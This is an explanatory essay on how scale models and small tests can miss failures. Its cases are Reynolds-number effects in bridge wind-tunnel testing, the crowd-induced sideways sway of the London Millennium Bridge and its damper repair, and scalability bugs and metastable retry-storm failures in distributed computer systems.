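Schewe (1999), in *Influence of the Reynolds Numbers on the Unsteady and Steady Behaviour*, reported tests on a section of this approach span in a high-pressure wind tunnel at Göttingen, Germany. Compressing air makes it much denser but only slightly more viscous, so at pressures of up to 100 bar a small model can reach very high Reynolds numbers without a faster wind. At a Reynolds number of 5 million, near the full-size value, the Strouhal number was 20% higher and the drag was lower than at 50,000.

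Raising the Strouhal number by 20% lowers the predicted critical speed from 23 to about 19 metres per second. The Reynolds number therefore accounts for nearly four of the five metres per second by which the prediction was wrong. *Bridge deck aerodynamics* (Daniotti, 2022) draws on Schewe and Larsen's interpretation to trace the change to the air beneath the deck. At low Reynolds numbers the wake is wide, so drag is high and vortices form slowly. At higher Reynolds numbers turbulence sets in at a different place, the wake narrows and vortices form faster. Turbulence in the natural wind may explain the remaining metre per second, since Daniotti found that it raised the Strouhal number of another deck.

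Tests of that 1:80 model in ordinary air at practical speeds could not have shown the lower threshold. A small model in compressed air did show it, so the obstacle was the Reynolds number rather than the model's size itself. But the engineers would not pay for such a test until the vibrations gave them a reason to doubt the sharp-edge assumption.

### Comparing models with full-size bridges

Scanlan, who had built much of his method on small section models, judged in 2002 that the sharp-edge assumption was "mostly unverified." He considered it practically impossible to reproduce full-scale Reynolds numbers in ordinary low-speed wind tunnels, and saw a similar problem with the turbulence of natural wind. He thought engineers often dismissed these questions or dealt with them too briefly.

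Daniotti later tested the assumption on the Lysefjord Bridge in Norway by comparing a year of measurements with results from a 1:50 section model. A wind sensor just behind the bridge deck recorded the vortices in the deck's wake. The Reynolds number was 36,000 in the model and between 1.1 and 2.7 million on the bridge. With the wind blowing almost straight across the deck, the Strouhal number was 0.190 in the model's turbulent air and 0.187 on the bridge in moderately turbulent wind. A 20% shift like the one at the Great Belt would have raised the full-size value to about 0.23. However, the bridge readings scattered by about 12%, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few per cent.

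The shape of the deck may explain why one model failed and the other succeeded. The Great Belt approach spans are 3.7 times as wide as they are deep, while the Lysefjord deck has a ratio of 4.7. The Great Belt main span, where ordinary tunnel tests gave an accurate Strouhal number, has a ratio of 7.8. Slender decks seem less sensitive, but three bridges are too few to establish a rule, and Daniotti recommends judging each design separately. Nicese, Marra and colleagues (2025) point out that steel box-girder bridges can also vibrate violently because of vortices, but researchers have studied their less streamlined sections less systematically than those of long-span bridges.

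Small details can matter more than the Reynolds number. For the Gjemnessund Bridge, also in Norway, Daniotti cites a Strouhal number of 0.23 for the bare deck and 0.13 for the deck with its railings and other equipment. Leaving these parts off a model would make the predicted critical wind speed more than 40% too low. Even if the model includes a railing, one only a few millimetres high may not affect the airflow as the full-size railing does.

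A scale model can correctly predict the wind speed at which a structure will vibrate and still underestimate how far it will move. Cheng and colleagues found that vortices moved real long-span bridges up and down much further than they moved models. On one suspension bridge with a span of 1,650 metres, researchers recorded 37 episodes of vibration, with much larger vertical movements than a section model had shown. The model also twisted, but the bridge did not twist during the monitoring.

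Predictions of how bridges respond to gusts have been more accurate. For the Tsing Ma Bridge in Hong Kong, researchers calculated the deck's accelerations from wind-tunnel data and winds measured during a typhoon, and the results generally agreed with accelerations recorded on the bridge. Cheng and colleagues also warn against blaming the model for every disagreement. In their experience, some field measurements, which are taken in wind that researchers cannot control, were less accurate than the tunnel tests they were used to check.

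### Why wind design has still been reliable

Engineers have a good reply to these criticisms. Scanlan himself noted that no comparable wind disaster had occurred in the six decades after Tacoma Narrows, and he credited the serious development of bridge aerodynamics. Errors in a model's individual measurements need not produce an equally large error in the predicted flutter speed. *Reynolds number and scale effects on aerodynamic properties of streamlined bridge decks* (Ma and Feng, 2022) compared section models at 1:100 and 1:60. Drag changed clearly with the Reynolds number, and the model's scale affected the steady forces even at the same Reynolds number. But two of the effects on aerodynamic damping worked in opposite directions, so the predicted flutter speed changed much less. Where it changed most, the smaller model's prediction was conservative.

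Engineers can also look for a Reynolds effect before they build by testing models at several scales. For the Ikara Bridge in Japan, researchers tested sections at 1:121, 1:40 and 1:20 to see whether the Strouhal number changed. If a result drifts as the model grows, the full-size value may differ, although a steady result over that range cannot rule out a change at larger scales. Bolster and colleagues calculate that a 6-metre model of a 110-metre submarine, towed at 10 knots, reaches only about 1/36 of the full-size Reynolds number. NASA's National Transonic Facility, a wind tunnel that uses very cold gas, has reached a Reynolds number of about a billion, close to the submarine's value.

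A computer can simulate the wind around a bridge at full size. *Full-scale computational fluid dynamics study on wind condition* (Zhu, McCrum and colleagues, 2023) did this for the central tower and 788 metres of deck of the Queensferry Crossing in Scotland, dividing the air into about 85 million cells. The results agreed well with readings from wind sensors on the bridge. This is useful evidence about the wind around the structure, but not about whether the deck would vibrate. Simulating at full size avoids the problem of scale but relies on assumptions that also need checking, in this case an approximate model of turbulence and cells no smaller than 27 centimetres across.

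A simulation may keep the low Reynolds number of a tunnel test. *Aerodynamic study of a suspension bridge deck by CFD simulations* used a value of 160,000 and obtained forces that generally agreed with wind-tunnel results. The simulated drop in wind speed behind the deck also matched full-scale measurements. Agreement with the tunnel alone would have been weak evidence about the real bridge, because both methods used the same Reynolds number.

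The same caution applies to Scanlan's figure of 10% agreement for the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, which concerns a 1:100 model and not the bridge itself. The agreement supports the method of adding up the forces on short sections, but it cannot reveal an error that the low Reynolds number introduces into both the section tests and the model of the whole bridge.

Safety margins compensate for some of the models' errors. If designers require a flutter speed well above the strongest wind they expect, a prediction can be 10% too high without endangering the bridge. Margins are harder to apply to vortex vibrations, which often occur in moderate winds, but these vibrations usually stop growing at a limited size, and owners can correct them later. Engineers fitted guide vanes, which steer the air around the lower corners of the deck, to the main span of the Great Belt bridge and to two Norwegian bridges.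 The good safety record is therefore stronger evidence for the combination of testing, margins and repairs than for the accuracy of any one model.

A scale model provides evidence only about effects whose governing numbers it preserves, and engineers need a theory of the failure to know which numbers those are. A model built to check Moisseiff's deflection theory could have reproduced weight, stiffness and steady loads perfectly without ever being tested in a wind tunnel. Dimensional analysis would not have revealed the omission, because it works only with the quantities someone has chosen to include. As Sonin warns, "If the starting point is wrong, so is the answer." For a footbridge, those quantities have to include the people walking on it, and a crowd cannot be reproduced at reduced scale.

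## The London Millennium Bridge and the critical number of walkers

The London Millennium Bridge carries pedestrians over the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern gallery. Up to 100,000 people crossed it on its opening day, 10 June 2000, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed from side to side under the larger crowds, between about 0.5 and 1.1 times a second. Two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, write in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that the swaying started when many people were on the bridge and died down when the number fell or people stopped walking. When the swaying was at its worst, people had trouble walking and held on to the handrails, which kept the motion from growing further.

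ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades* reports that the deck swayed up to 7 centimetres to each side, at 0.95 cycles a second. This motion produces a peak sideways acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the same figure that Douglas Taylor, whose company later made the bridge's dampers, gives in *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge*. On 11 June fewer people were allowed on at a time, but the swaying kept returning, and the bridge closed on 12 June.

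### Why the design checks missed the sway

The bridge is a very flat suspension bridge with spans of 81, 144 and 108 metres and a deck 4 metres wide. Its cables run beside the deck and rise only 2.3 metres over the centre span. Cables this flat have to be extremely tight. Their tension equals the weight of about 2,300 tonnes and gives the bridge nearly the same stiffness sideways as up and down.

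The vertical movements on opening day stayed within the limits Arup had predicted. Designers concentrated on vertical movement because a walker's downward push is roughly ten times as strong as the sideways one. The sideways push also repeats half as often. Someone who takes two steps a second pushes down twice a second, but the steps push alternately left and right, so the sideways force repeats once a second, or at 1 hertz (Hz).

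Before 2000, designers generally assumed that the sideways pushes of a crowd would nearly cancel. If N people each push with a force G and step at random times, their combined push is typically about G√N. With G at 30 newtons, 2,000 people would push with about 1,300 newtons, compared with 60,000 if they all marched in step. This arithmetic is correct as long as the bridge's motion does not change how people push. Like deflection theory at Tacoma Narrows, it omits forces that depend on the structure's movement.

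### Arup's crowd tests

When the bridge closed, its engineers lacked the data they needed to repair it. *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, a statement from the time, says very little data existed on the sideways force from pedestrians. During the summer of 2000, Arup had people walk on moving platforms at Imperial College London and the University of Southampton. The firm decided that only the bridge itself could reproduce the exact conditions, and in July it ran the first crowd test there with 100 people. Later tests used up to 275 people.

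David Newland, a Cambridge engineer who advised the bridge's main funder, describes the tests in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. The engineers first shook the empty bridge with a machine to measure its natural frequencies and damping. They then asked people to walk back and forth across a single span at a pace that matched its sideways frequency. On the north span, which has room for about 700 people, they added walkers in stages. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, then grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test.

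Arup could calculate the walkers' force from these tests. The engineers already knew how much energy the bridge's own damping removed, so the recorded motion showed how much the walkers must be putting in. The result was close to a straight line:

F = k V

Here F is the average sideways force per person that acts in time with the motion, V is the sideways speed of the deck and k is a constant. Angus Low and Peter Burnton of Arup recommend a k of 300 newtons per metre per second in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*. At a deck speed of 0.1 metres per second, each person would push with 30 newtons in the direction the deck was already moving.

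Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues concluded in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001) that the same swaying could happen on any bridge with a sideways natural frequency below about 1.3 Hz and enough people on it. The result does not depend on the Millennium Bridge's unusual shape.

### The formula for the critical number

Because the walkers' force is proportional to the deck's velocity and pushes with the motion, it acts as negative damping. If c₀ is the bridge's own damping and each walker contributes an average of σ, the total is

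c_T = c₀ + N σ

This is the net damping from the first section, with σ, a negative number, in place of −g. It reaches zero at

N_crit = −c₀/σ

*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) sets c₀, the damping of the bridge without walkers, at 29,251 N·s/m (newton-seconds per metre) for the north span. With a threshold of about 165 people, σ, the average damping each walker contributes, is −29,251/165, or about −177 N·s/m. Total damping would be about 11,600 N·s/m with 100 walkers and about −6,100 N·s/m with 200.

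With slightly more walkers than the threshold, the sway would grow slowly. For a moving mass of 113,000 kilograms, ten walkers above the threshold would double the sway about every minute and a half.

The figure of −177 N·s/m per walker comes from a model and depends on a damping value much higher than other sources give. Engineers usually state damping as a percentage of critical damping, the least damping at which a displaced structure returns to rest without swinging past it. The model's value of 29,251 N·s/m is 2% of critical. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, use 0.75% for the same span, or about 11,000 N·s/m. Newland gives typical values of 1% or less for the bridge, and Taylor about 0.5%. With damping of 11,000 N·s/m, the same threshold implies only −67 N·s/m per walker.

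Low and Burnton's design formula can serve as a check:

N = 4π c f M / (μ k)

In this formula, c is the damping as a fraction of critical damping, f is the sideways frequency in hertz, M is the moving mass of the span, and μ accounts for people near the ends of the span, where the deck hardly moves. For a span that bows sideways in a smooth curve, μ is 0.5, so the average walker contributes −150 N·s/m. The formula then gives a threshold of 73 people with Strogatz and colleagues' damping and 195 with Belykh and colleagues', while the threshold observed in the test was 166. The observed threshold is therefore more certain than the damping figures that researchers have used to explain it.

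A crowd test can also overestimate the critical number of walkers. Strogatz and colleagues point out that Arup added people faster than the sway could build up, since it grows most slowly just above the critical number. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start immediately when the number of walkers exceeded the critical number. They suspect it sometimes needed a trigger, such as a gust of wind, and advise designers to assume that one will occur.

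### The case for synchronised steps

The formula does not explain why people push in the direction of the motion. Arup first proposed that walkers fall into step with the bridge. By chance, enough people step together to move the deck slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with that movement, their pushes increase the movement, and still more people fall into step.

Strogatz and colleagues turned this account into a mathematical model. Bruno Eckhardt and Edward Ott had independently developed an equivalent one, and Eckhardt and colleagues published a fuller treatment in 2007. Each walker i has a position in the walking cycle, Θ, which advances at the walker's natural rate, Ω, until the bridge moves:

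Θᵢ' = Ωᵢ + C A sin(Ψ − Θᵢ + α)

A is the size of the sway, Ψ is the bridge's position in its own cycle, α is a fixed offset and C measures how strongly the sway shifts a person's rhythm. People lock on to the bridge if their natural rate is within C A of the bridge's. On the paper's figures, a sway of 5 millimetres would capture about a tenth of the crowd and a sway of 20 millimetres more than a third. A larger sway therefore recruits more walkers, who enlarge it further. The critical number is

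N_c = 4 ζ K / (π G C P)

where ζ is the damping as a fraction of critical, K is the stiffness of the span, G is the strength of one person's push and P measures how many people naturally walk at close to the bridge's frequency.

This formula gives 148 people for the north span. Nobody had measured C, so Strogatz and colleagues chose it to fit the threshold observed in the test, and the agreement is therefore not independent evidence for the formula. They could then compare the model's other predictions with the tests. The model gave the right size of sway, about 20 millimetres, and a force roughly proportional to the deck's velocity, as Arup had found. However, it predicted that the sway would take two to three times as long to build up as it actually did. Strogatz and colleagues call the equation for the walkers tentative and propose testing it on one person at a time.

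The model also implies that if everybody naturally walked at the bridge's own frequency, P would be infinite and the critical number would fall to zero. *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) objects to this result because it means the bridge would sway under even a tiny crowd.

### The case for balance

Four days after the opening, the Nobel laureate Brian Josephson wrote a letter arguing that the problem had little to do with walking in step. He compared the crowd to several people standing up at once in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance can make it rock more. Macdonald (2009), in *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*, developed this idea using a standard model of human balance, in which the body is an upside-down pendulum that tips sideways over whichever foot is on the ground.

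A walker's foot lands slightly outside the middle of the body, so the leg leans and pushes the deck outwards. When one person on the bridge has only the left foot down and another has only the right, their pushes go in opposite directions and cancel.

If the deck moves left, it carries both feet with it while the bodies lag behind. The left foot is now further from that walker's body, so the leg leans more and pushes harder to the left. The right foot is closer to the other walker's body, so that leg is more upright and pushes less to the right. The pushes no longer cancel, and the net push is to the left, the direction the deck is moving. With the body weight and leg length that Belykh and colleagues use, each centimetre of movement changes one person's push by about 6.4 newtons.

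This extra push adds energy on average because walkers lift their feet. Each step starts the process again from wherever the deck is then, so the push tends to go with the direction of movement. If people kept their feet planted, the push would depend only on the deck's position, and the return swing would remove the energy added on the way out.

Walkers also correct their balance with the next step, placing the foot further out when their body is moving sideways faster. In the model, an extra 10 centimetres per second shifts the foot by about 3.5 centimetres. On a swaying bridge, steps therefore vary in width, and the sideways pushes vary partly in time with the bridge. People can do all of this without changing their pace or falling into step with anyone.

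The size and even the sign of the effect depend on the details of the model. Walkers take energy out of the bridge in a version where they correct for their speed relative to the moving deck, but put energy in if they correct for their speed relative to the fixed surroundings. Belykh and colleagues cite virtual reality experiments in the laboratory that give some support to the second version, but they accept that the evidence is limited and that a crowd may include both kinds of walker.

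They tested the theory in three computer models, adding one person to a simulated bridge every 20 seconds:

- In the first model, walkers adjust the width of their steps but never the timing, so they cannot synchronise.
- In the second, the timing shifts a little as a side effect of wider and narrower steps.
- In the third, walkers have a strong tendency to lock on to the bridge.

In all three models, large sway began when the total damping c_T fell below zero. Walkers in the second and third models became more coordinated only after the sway had started, and their coordination usually stopped it from growing. In the first model, where walkers could not adjust their timing, the sway grew without limit.

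The third model is the most persuasive of the three because it was built to synchronise easily. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh had used a similar model in 2016 to argue that the bridge could not sway widely unless walkers synchronised with it, though they doubted that this had started the motion. But the simulation results depend on their assumptions, including damping of 2% of critical. If the true figure was 0.75%, about 62 walkers, each contributing −177 N·s/m, would have destabilised the span.

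### Observations on other bridges

Belykh and colleagues also collected about 30 cases of bridges that swayed sideways under pedestrians. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol is the hardest to explain by people walking in step. Macdonald fitted it with motion sensors to record its movement as crowds returned from a balloon festival. It swayed in two ways at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz. Neither frequency matched the average walking rhythm, and people cannot walk in step with both at once.

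The crowd tests in London had produced similar evidence. At 0.48 Hz, the lowest frequency in the tests, people kept walking faster than the roughly one step a second that would have matched the bridge. Low and Burnton describe a "snaking walk", like that of passengers on a rolling ship, in which people let the deck carry their path from side to side.

Other observations are less clear. A video study of the Toda Park Bridge in Japan estimated that at most 20% of the crowd walked in time with it. On Japan's Maple Valley bridge, sensors at walkers' waists showed that some matched its frequency and drifted in and out of step. Many of the other bridges are listed as "no evidence", which often means only that nobody recorded footsteps. The well-known video of the London opening shows people rocking together, but their heads and shoulders would move with the bridge even if their feet landed at different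 times.

Walkers' efforts to keep their balance explain the start of the sway better than synchronised steps do, because they also account for sway on bridges and at frequencies that synchronisation does not explain. Synchronised steps may still have made the sway worse in London once the deck was moving. Arup's law F = k V holds under either explanation, and Newland attributed the linear relationship partly to more people falling into step as the deck moved more.

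Recent experiments have focused on how people place their feet. In *Determinants of pedestrian mediolateral foot placement in walking* (2024), Bocian, Burn and colleagues had people walk under different sideways motions and virtual scenes. The rule linking foot position to the body's sideways speed still held, and what people could see did not affect the part of their force that adds or removes damping. In *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading* (2025), Czaplewski and Bocian built on a version of the pendulum model that is calibrated with treadmill data and predicts the forces from a person's build and gait.

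*Pedestrian-Induced Lateral Sway Analysis of Flexible Suspension Footbridges under Geometric Nonlinearity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another possible cause of swaying, in which vertical forces above a critical level make a flexible bridge suddenly start moving sideways. This is unlikely to have been the main cause in London because, according to Strogatz and colleagues, a laboratory platform that could move only sideways reproduced the instability.

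The older explanation is still used outside bridge engineering. For example, a *PhD Research Summary* (2025) on coupled lasers presents the Millennium Bridge as an established case of crowd synchronisation.

### Avoiding frequencies or adding damping

The two explanations lead to different advice for designers. If the sway requires people to walk in step with the bridge, a designer can prevent it by keeping the bridge's sideways frequency away from the rhythm of walking. The US design guide that Belykh, Jeter and Belykh examined in 2016 set a minimum sideways frequency of 1.3 Hz and gave no explicit method for calculating how a crowd and a bridge affect each other.

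Above 1.3 Hz the two sides largely agree, since few people walk fast enough to excite the bridge. They disagree about very flexible bridges. To match a bridge that sways at 0.4 Hz, people would have to slow their steps by a factor of about 2.5, which is hard to imagine in a crowd. A designer who relied on synchronisation could therefore decide that the bridge needed no dampers and save a lot of money. Belykh and colleagues call this dangerous because in their models walkers can supply negative damping at any frequency in the range they studied. The critical number in those models was lowest when the bridge swayed somewhat faster than people walked, rather than when the two frequencies matched.

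In both explanations' formulas, the critical number of walkers is proportional to the damping, so doubling the damping doubles the number of people the bridge can carry without swaying. But designers rarely know how much damping a bridge will have before it is built. Low and Burnton cite 0.4% of critical damping for one recent steel footbridge and a textbook value of 0.3% for similar structures, and they suspect that improvements in steelmaking are lowering these figures.

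### The repair

Arup considered stiffening the bridge until all its sideways frequencies were above 1.3 Hz. The centre span swayed at 0.49 Hz, so its frequency would have had to rise nearly threefold. Because frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, the span would have needed to be about nine times as stiff, and more than ten times as stiff to offset the weight of the extra steel. Bracing the deck would have added only a few per cent to the stiffness, because nearly all of it comes from the tight cables.

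Extra piers would have obstructed ships. The owner refused to limit the number of people on the bridge, even temporarily. Motors that pushed back against the sway would have needed a guaranteed power supply and could have controlled only one or two of the bridge's several ways of swaying.

That left damping. Arup designed for 2 people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 at the peak on opening day. For the centre span this means 1,152 people. The deck weighs 2 tonnes per metre, and roughly half the mass of a span counts as moving mass when it bows sideways, or 144,000 kilograms. Rearranging Low and Burnton's formula gives

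c = N μ k / (4π f M) = 1,152 × 0.5 × 300 / (4π × 0.49 × 144,000) ≈ 0.19

Arup calculated that the bridge needed just over 20% of critical damping, at least twenty times what it had. The frequency f is in the denominator of the formula for required damping, so slower sway needs more damping, whereas a designer who only avoided walking frequencies would expect it to need less.

The repair used 37 viscous dampers, cylinders in which a moving piston forces fluid through small holes. Seventeen sit under the deck, sixteen connect to the piers and four connect to the ground. When the bridge sways, neighbouring parts of the deck slide slightly past each other, and steel frames transfer the combined movement from 16 metres of deck to each damper under the deck. Arup also added more than 50 tuned mass dampers, heavy weights on springs that move against the vibration. Most of these guard against vertical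 motion, which had not been a problem.

The dampers had to respond to movements as small as 0.025 millimetres. Friction in ordinary seals would keep a damper from moving under small forces, so the total damping would remain negative for small movements and the sway would begin as before. Taylor's company instead used flexible metal bellows that it had developed for satellites. After crowd tests in January 2002, the bridge reopened on 22 February. Taylor reports that the peak acceleration fell from 0.25 g to 0.006 g.

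The repaired bridge still has a critical number, but a crowd can hardly reach it. Arup found that above about 1.8 people per square metre, people are too tightly packed to walk normally and push less on the deck. Few designers can afford so large a margin. The IJburg cycle bridge in Amsterdam has dampers for only 0.5 people per square metre. Its designers and the client agreed on that figure because few pedestrians were likely to use the bridge and a higher figure would have cost much more.

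### Small crowds and forgotten cases

An article in Ingenia concludes from the Millennium Bridge that a bridge's good behaviour under less than the critical load is "not a guide to its future performance" once the number of users reaches the threshold. This holds for the size of the sway, which is what users notice and what most owners would record. On the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, roughly doubling the crowd from 73 people to 145 increased the sideways acceleration sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2 metres per second squared.

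The statement is too strong if "performance" includes damping, which engineers can measure under a partial load. In Newland's analysis, net damping falls linearly as walkers are added, so it would have halved with about 83 people on the north span, while the deck still felt steady.

Years of use, like a small trial, can fail to reveal that a bridge sways under a large crowd. The Golden Gate Bridge swayed under the crowd that celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1987, and the Brooklyn Bridge swayed when people packed it during the blackout of 2003. Both had carried traffic for decades, but rarely with enough people on foot at the same time to cause this.

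Engineers could have known about the problem before 2000. A 1972 report described a footbridge at Erlach in Germany that had swayed strongly under 300 to 400 people. Film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge of conventional design, swaying at about 0.7 Hz under a crowd of demonstrators. The study of the Toda Park Bridge appeared in 1993, and the Solférino footbridge in Paris swayed in 1999. Arup's engineers found that such cases had not been widely published and that practising bridge designers did not know of them.

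A designer could not have worked out the critical number from these reports, because none of them measured how the walkers' force depended on the bridge's motion. They did give good reason to test a light, flexible footbridge with people before opening it. About 170 walkers on the north span, less than a tenth of the crowd on opening day, would have been enough for such a test.

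## Computer systems that fail only when large or heavily loaded

Computer systems that run on hundreds of machines can also fail once they pass a certain size. Unlike the Millennium Bridge, which became steady again whenever the crowd thinned, some of them stay broken after the extra load has gone. Engineers have studied two mechanisms closely. In one, the work required for a routine task grows faster than the system does, until the task misses a deadline it had always met. In the other, an overload creates more work, which keeps the overload going.

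### Work that grows faster than the cluster

Cassandra is a database that spreads its data over a cluster of machines with no central controller. Each machine stores certain ranges of keys, the labels that identify the data. When machines join or leave, the others recalculate which machine stores which range. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) reports that a customer could expand a cluster from 50 machines to 100 without trouble, but going from 200 to 400 made it unstable.

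The work needed for the recalculation grew with the cube of the number of machines, N. Both expansions double the cluster, which multiplies the work by eight, but the second starts with much more work. The times below assume, for illustration, that the calculation takes 0.05 seconds with 100 machines.

| Machines | N³ | Time for one calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.006 s |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 s |
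| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.4 s |
| 400 | 64,000,000 | 3.2 s |

In tests, the real calculation took between 0.001 and 4 seconds. Every machine does the whole calculation itself, so adding a machine increases the work of all the others.

A delay of a few seconds matters because Cassandra's machines keep track of each other through short status messages, known as gossip, which they exchange about once a second. If no news of a machine arrives for too long, the others mark it as dead. A machine that is busy recalculating handles its gossip late, so the others mark live machines as dead and users cannot reach some of their data. When the late messages get through, the machines are marked as live again until the next delay. Engineers call this flapping. It is an interaction failure because the calculation gave correct answers and the failure detector followed its rules, but the calculation delayed the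 messages that the detector needed.

Cassandra's developers fixed this problem and then met it again several times. In the first bug report that Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues traced, which concerned removing a machine, the cost was proportional to

M N³ log³ N

where M is the number of changes to key ranges that a message announces. The logarithms matter too. They raise the cost of 400 machines, relative to 100, from 64 times to about 141 times. The developers reduced the cost to M N² log² N. Soon afterwards, Cassandra began to divide each machine into many virtual ones, for example 256, and N became the number of virtual machines. A cluster of 10 real machines then needed as much calculation as 2,560 had needed before, and the developers had to redesign the method completely.

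About a year later, the flapping returned for a different reason. A new version of the code locked the shared table of machines during the calculation, so the gossip had to wait until the calculation finished. Another bug appeared when a customer started a cluster of more than 500 machines from scratch. Starting from scratch used code that never ran when a cluster grew gradually, so a customer who had reached 500 machines that way might not have found the bug.

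### Why earlier checks missed the bugs

Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues collected 38 scalability bugs, faults whose symptoms appear only in large clusters, from seven systems. Eleven were in HDFS, the file-storage part of Hadoop, and nine each were in the databases Cassandra and HBase. Heavy calculations that grew with the system's scale were involved in 47% of the bugs. The rest came from tasks that grew only in proportion to the system but unexpectedly ran one after another.

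Developers usually test on clusters at least ten times smaller than those their customers run. The researchers reproduced three of the Cassandra bugs on clusters of 32, 64, 128 and 256 nodes, where each node runs one copy of the database. Two of the three caused no flapping at 128 nodes. Larger tests are expensive, and a Hadoop developer they quote put the cost of a thousand-node cluster at thousands of dollars an hour. When the customer with more than 500 machines reported a bug, the developers fixing it did not have a cluster that large. The bugs in the study took an average of one month to fix, and up to five months.

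Checking the design on paper did not help either. Cassandra had adopted its failure detector partly because the design was supposed to work at large scale, but the proof left out the time machines need to process gossip while the cluster is changing. The developers tried to calculate the effect by hand for one bug but failed, because the real program had come to use gossip for many tasks that were not in the original design.

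Extrapolation means measuring behaviour on a few machines, perhaps four to eight, and projecting it to a larger number. If the small cluster never flaps, there is no trend in flapping to project. Timing the calculation would have been more useful, because the time rises steeply long before any machine appears dead. But a developer would first have to know which calculation to time. In one bug, the loops responsible were spread over nine functions and more than 1,000 lines of code. A slow calculation is also not always harmful. If the developers had released the lock on the table of machines sooner, the same calculation would not have delayed the gossip.

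Zhu and colleagues collected 444 such faults from ten systems. They attributed 196 to slow computation, 103 to unlimited use of memory or other resources, 32 to wasteful data structures and 113 to logic errors that surface only at large scale. One crash in Yarn, which schedules jobs on Hadoop clusters, came from a log message, which few testers would think to check at large scale. The program built a single message about all the machines leaving the cluster, and it ran out of memory when there were 2,000 or more.

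These collections contain only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so they cannot show how common such faults are. Keyword searches did not work, so eight people spent over a year checking more than 199,000 reports by hand. Many more faults probably remain undiscovered. Zhu and colleagues also built a tool that looks for them on a single machine, which flagged 334 pieces of problematic code in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and Ignite. Developers had confirmed five of these when the paper appeared.

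### Overload that outlasts its cause

A cluster with a scalability bug usually recovers once it is small enough again or the calculation has finished. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, described breakdowns that continue after the event that started them is over. Their framework has three states:

- In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from a temporary overload.
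- In the vulnerable state, the system copes with its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into lasting failure.
- In the metastable failure state, the system stays overloaded and does very little useful work, even though the original cause has gone.

The event that starts the overload is called the trigger, and the feedback loop that keeps it going is called the sustaining effect. The machines may be fully busy throughout the overload.

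Operators choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that deals with 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The application is supposed to refill the cache with the database's answers, but they now arrive too late to be stored. The cache therefore stays nearly empty even after it is working again, and the database stays overloaded.

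Brooker (2021) recommended the 2021 paper to anyone who runs large systems but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems. The bridges in earlier sections support this criticism, because a crowd's push on a moving deck is feedback of the same general kind as a sustaining effect.

### How retries sustain an overload

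When a program gets no answer in time, it usually sends its request again. Retrying works well when a message has been lost, but it adds to the load when a system is already overloaded. If retries keep a breakdown going, it is called a retry storm.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, give a small model of one. Time runs in steps. A server can handle s = 35 requests a step, users send r = 30 new ones, and a program repeats any unanswered request every T = 4 steps. The server therefore has a spare capacity of 5 requests a step. If P requests remain unanswered and keep repeating, they add P/T requests a step. The total exceeds the server's capacity when

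r + P/T > s, or P > (s − r) T = (35 − 30) × 4 = 20

So 20 unanswered requests are enough to use up all the spare capacity. With 40, the server receives 30 new requests and 10 retries per step, and the backlog grows by 5 each step.

This simplified estimate assumes that the waiting requests are already old enough to repeat. A server that takes requests in order would clear a queue of 20 in less than one step, before any of them repeated. For new requests to wait four steps, the queue has to reach about 4 × 35 = 140.

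Suppose a surge doubles the number of new requests to 60 a step, 25 more than the server can handle. If the surge lasts two steps, it leaves 50 requests in the queue. None of them waits the four steps that would trigger a retry, and the spare capacity clears the queue in ten steps. If the surge lasts eight steps, it leaves 200 requests, and a new arrival has to wait nearly six steps. Every new request is now sent at least twice. The server soon receives 60 or more requests a step, although users are again making only 30 new requests, and it spends much of its time on requests it has already answered.

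In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a large enough surge likewise made the backlog grow without limit, while a smaller one caused a brief disruption.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Each request timed out after 9 seconds, and the sender retried it up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to normal. Ten minutes later, the queue was still full. They place the turning point at a queue of roughly 65 to 100 requests, consistent with the estimate of 90 from multiplying capacity by timeout.

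Without retries, the spare capacity of 0.5 requests a second would clear a queue of 100 in a little over three minutes. Classical queueing theory has no metastable state in this case, because even a full queue eventually empties if requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them. An engineer who checked only that the arrival rate of 9.5 requests a second was below the capacity of 10 would wrongly conclude that the server was safe.

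How low would the load have to be to rule out a lasting failure? Huang and colleagues derive a limit:

C_stable = C / (w_L w_C)

Here C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. With three retries, one request can become four, so w_L is 4. If the capacity does not fall, w_C is 1, and the safe load for the server above is 10/4, or 2.5 requests a second, which leaves three quarters of the capacity unused. If retries are unlimited, no load is certain to be safe.

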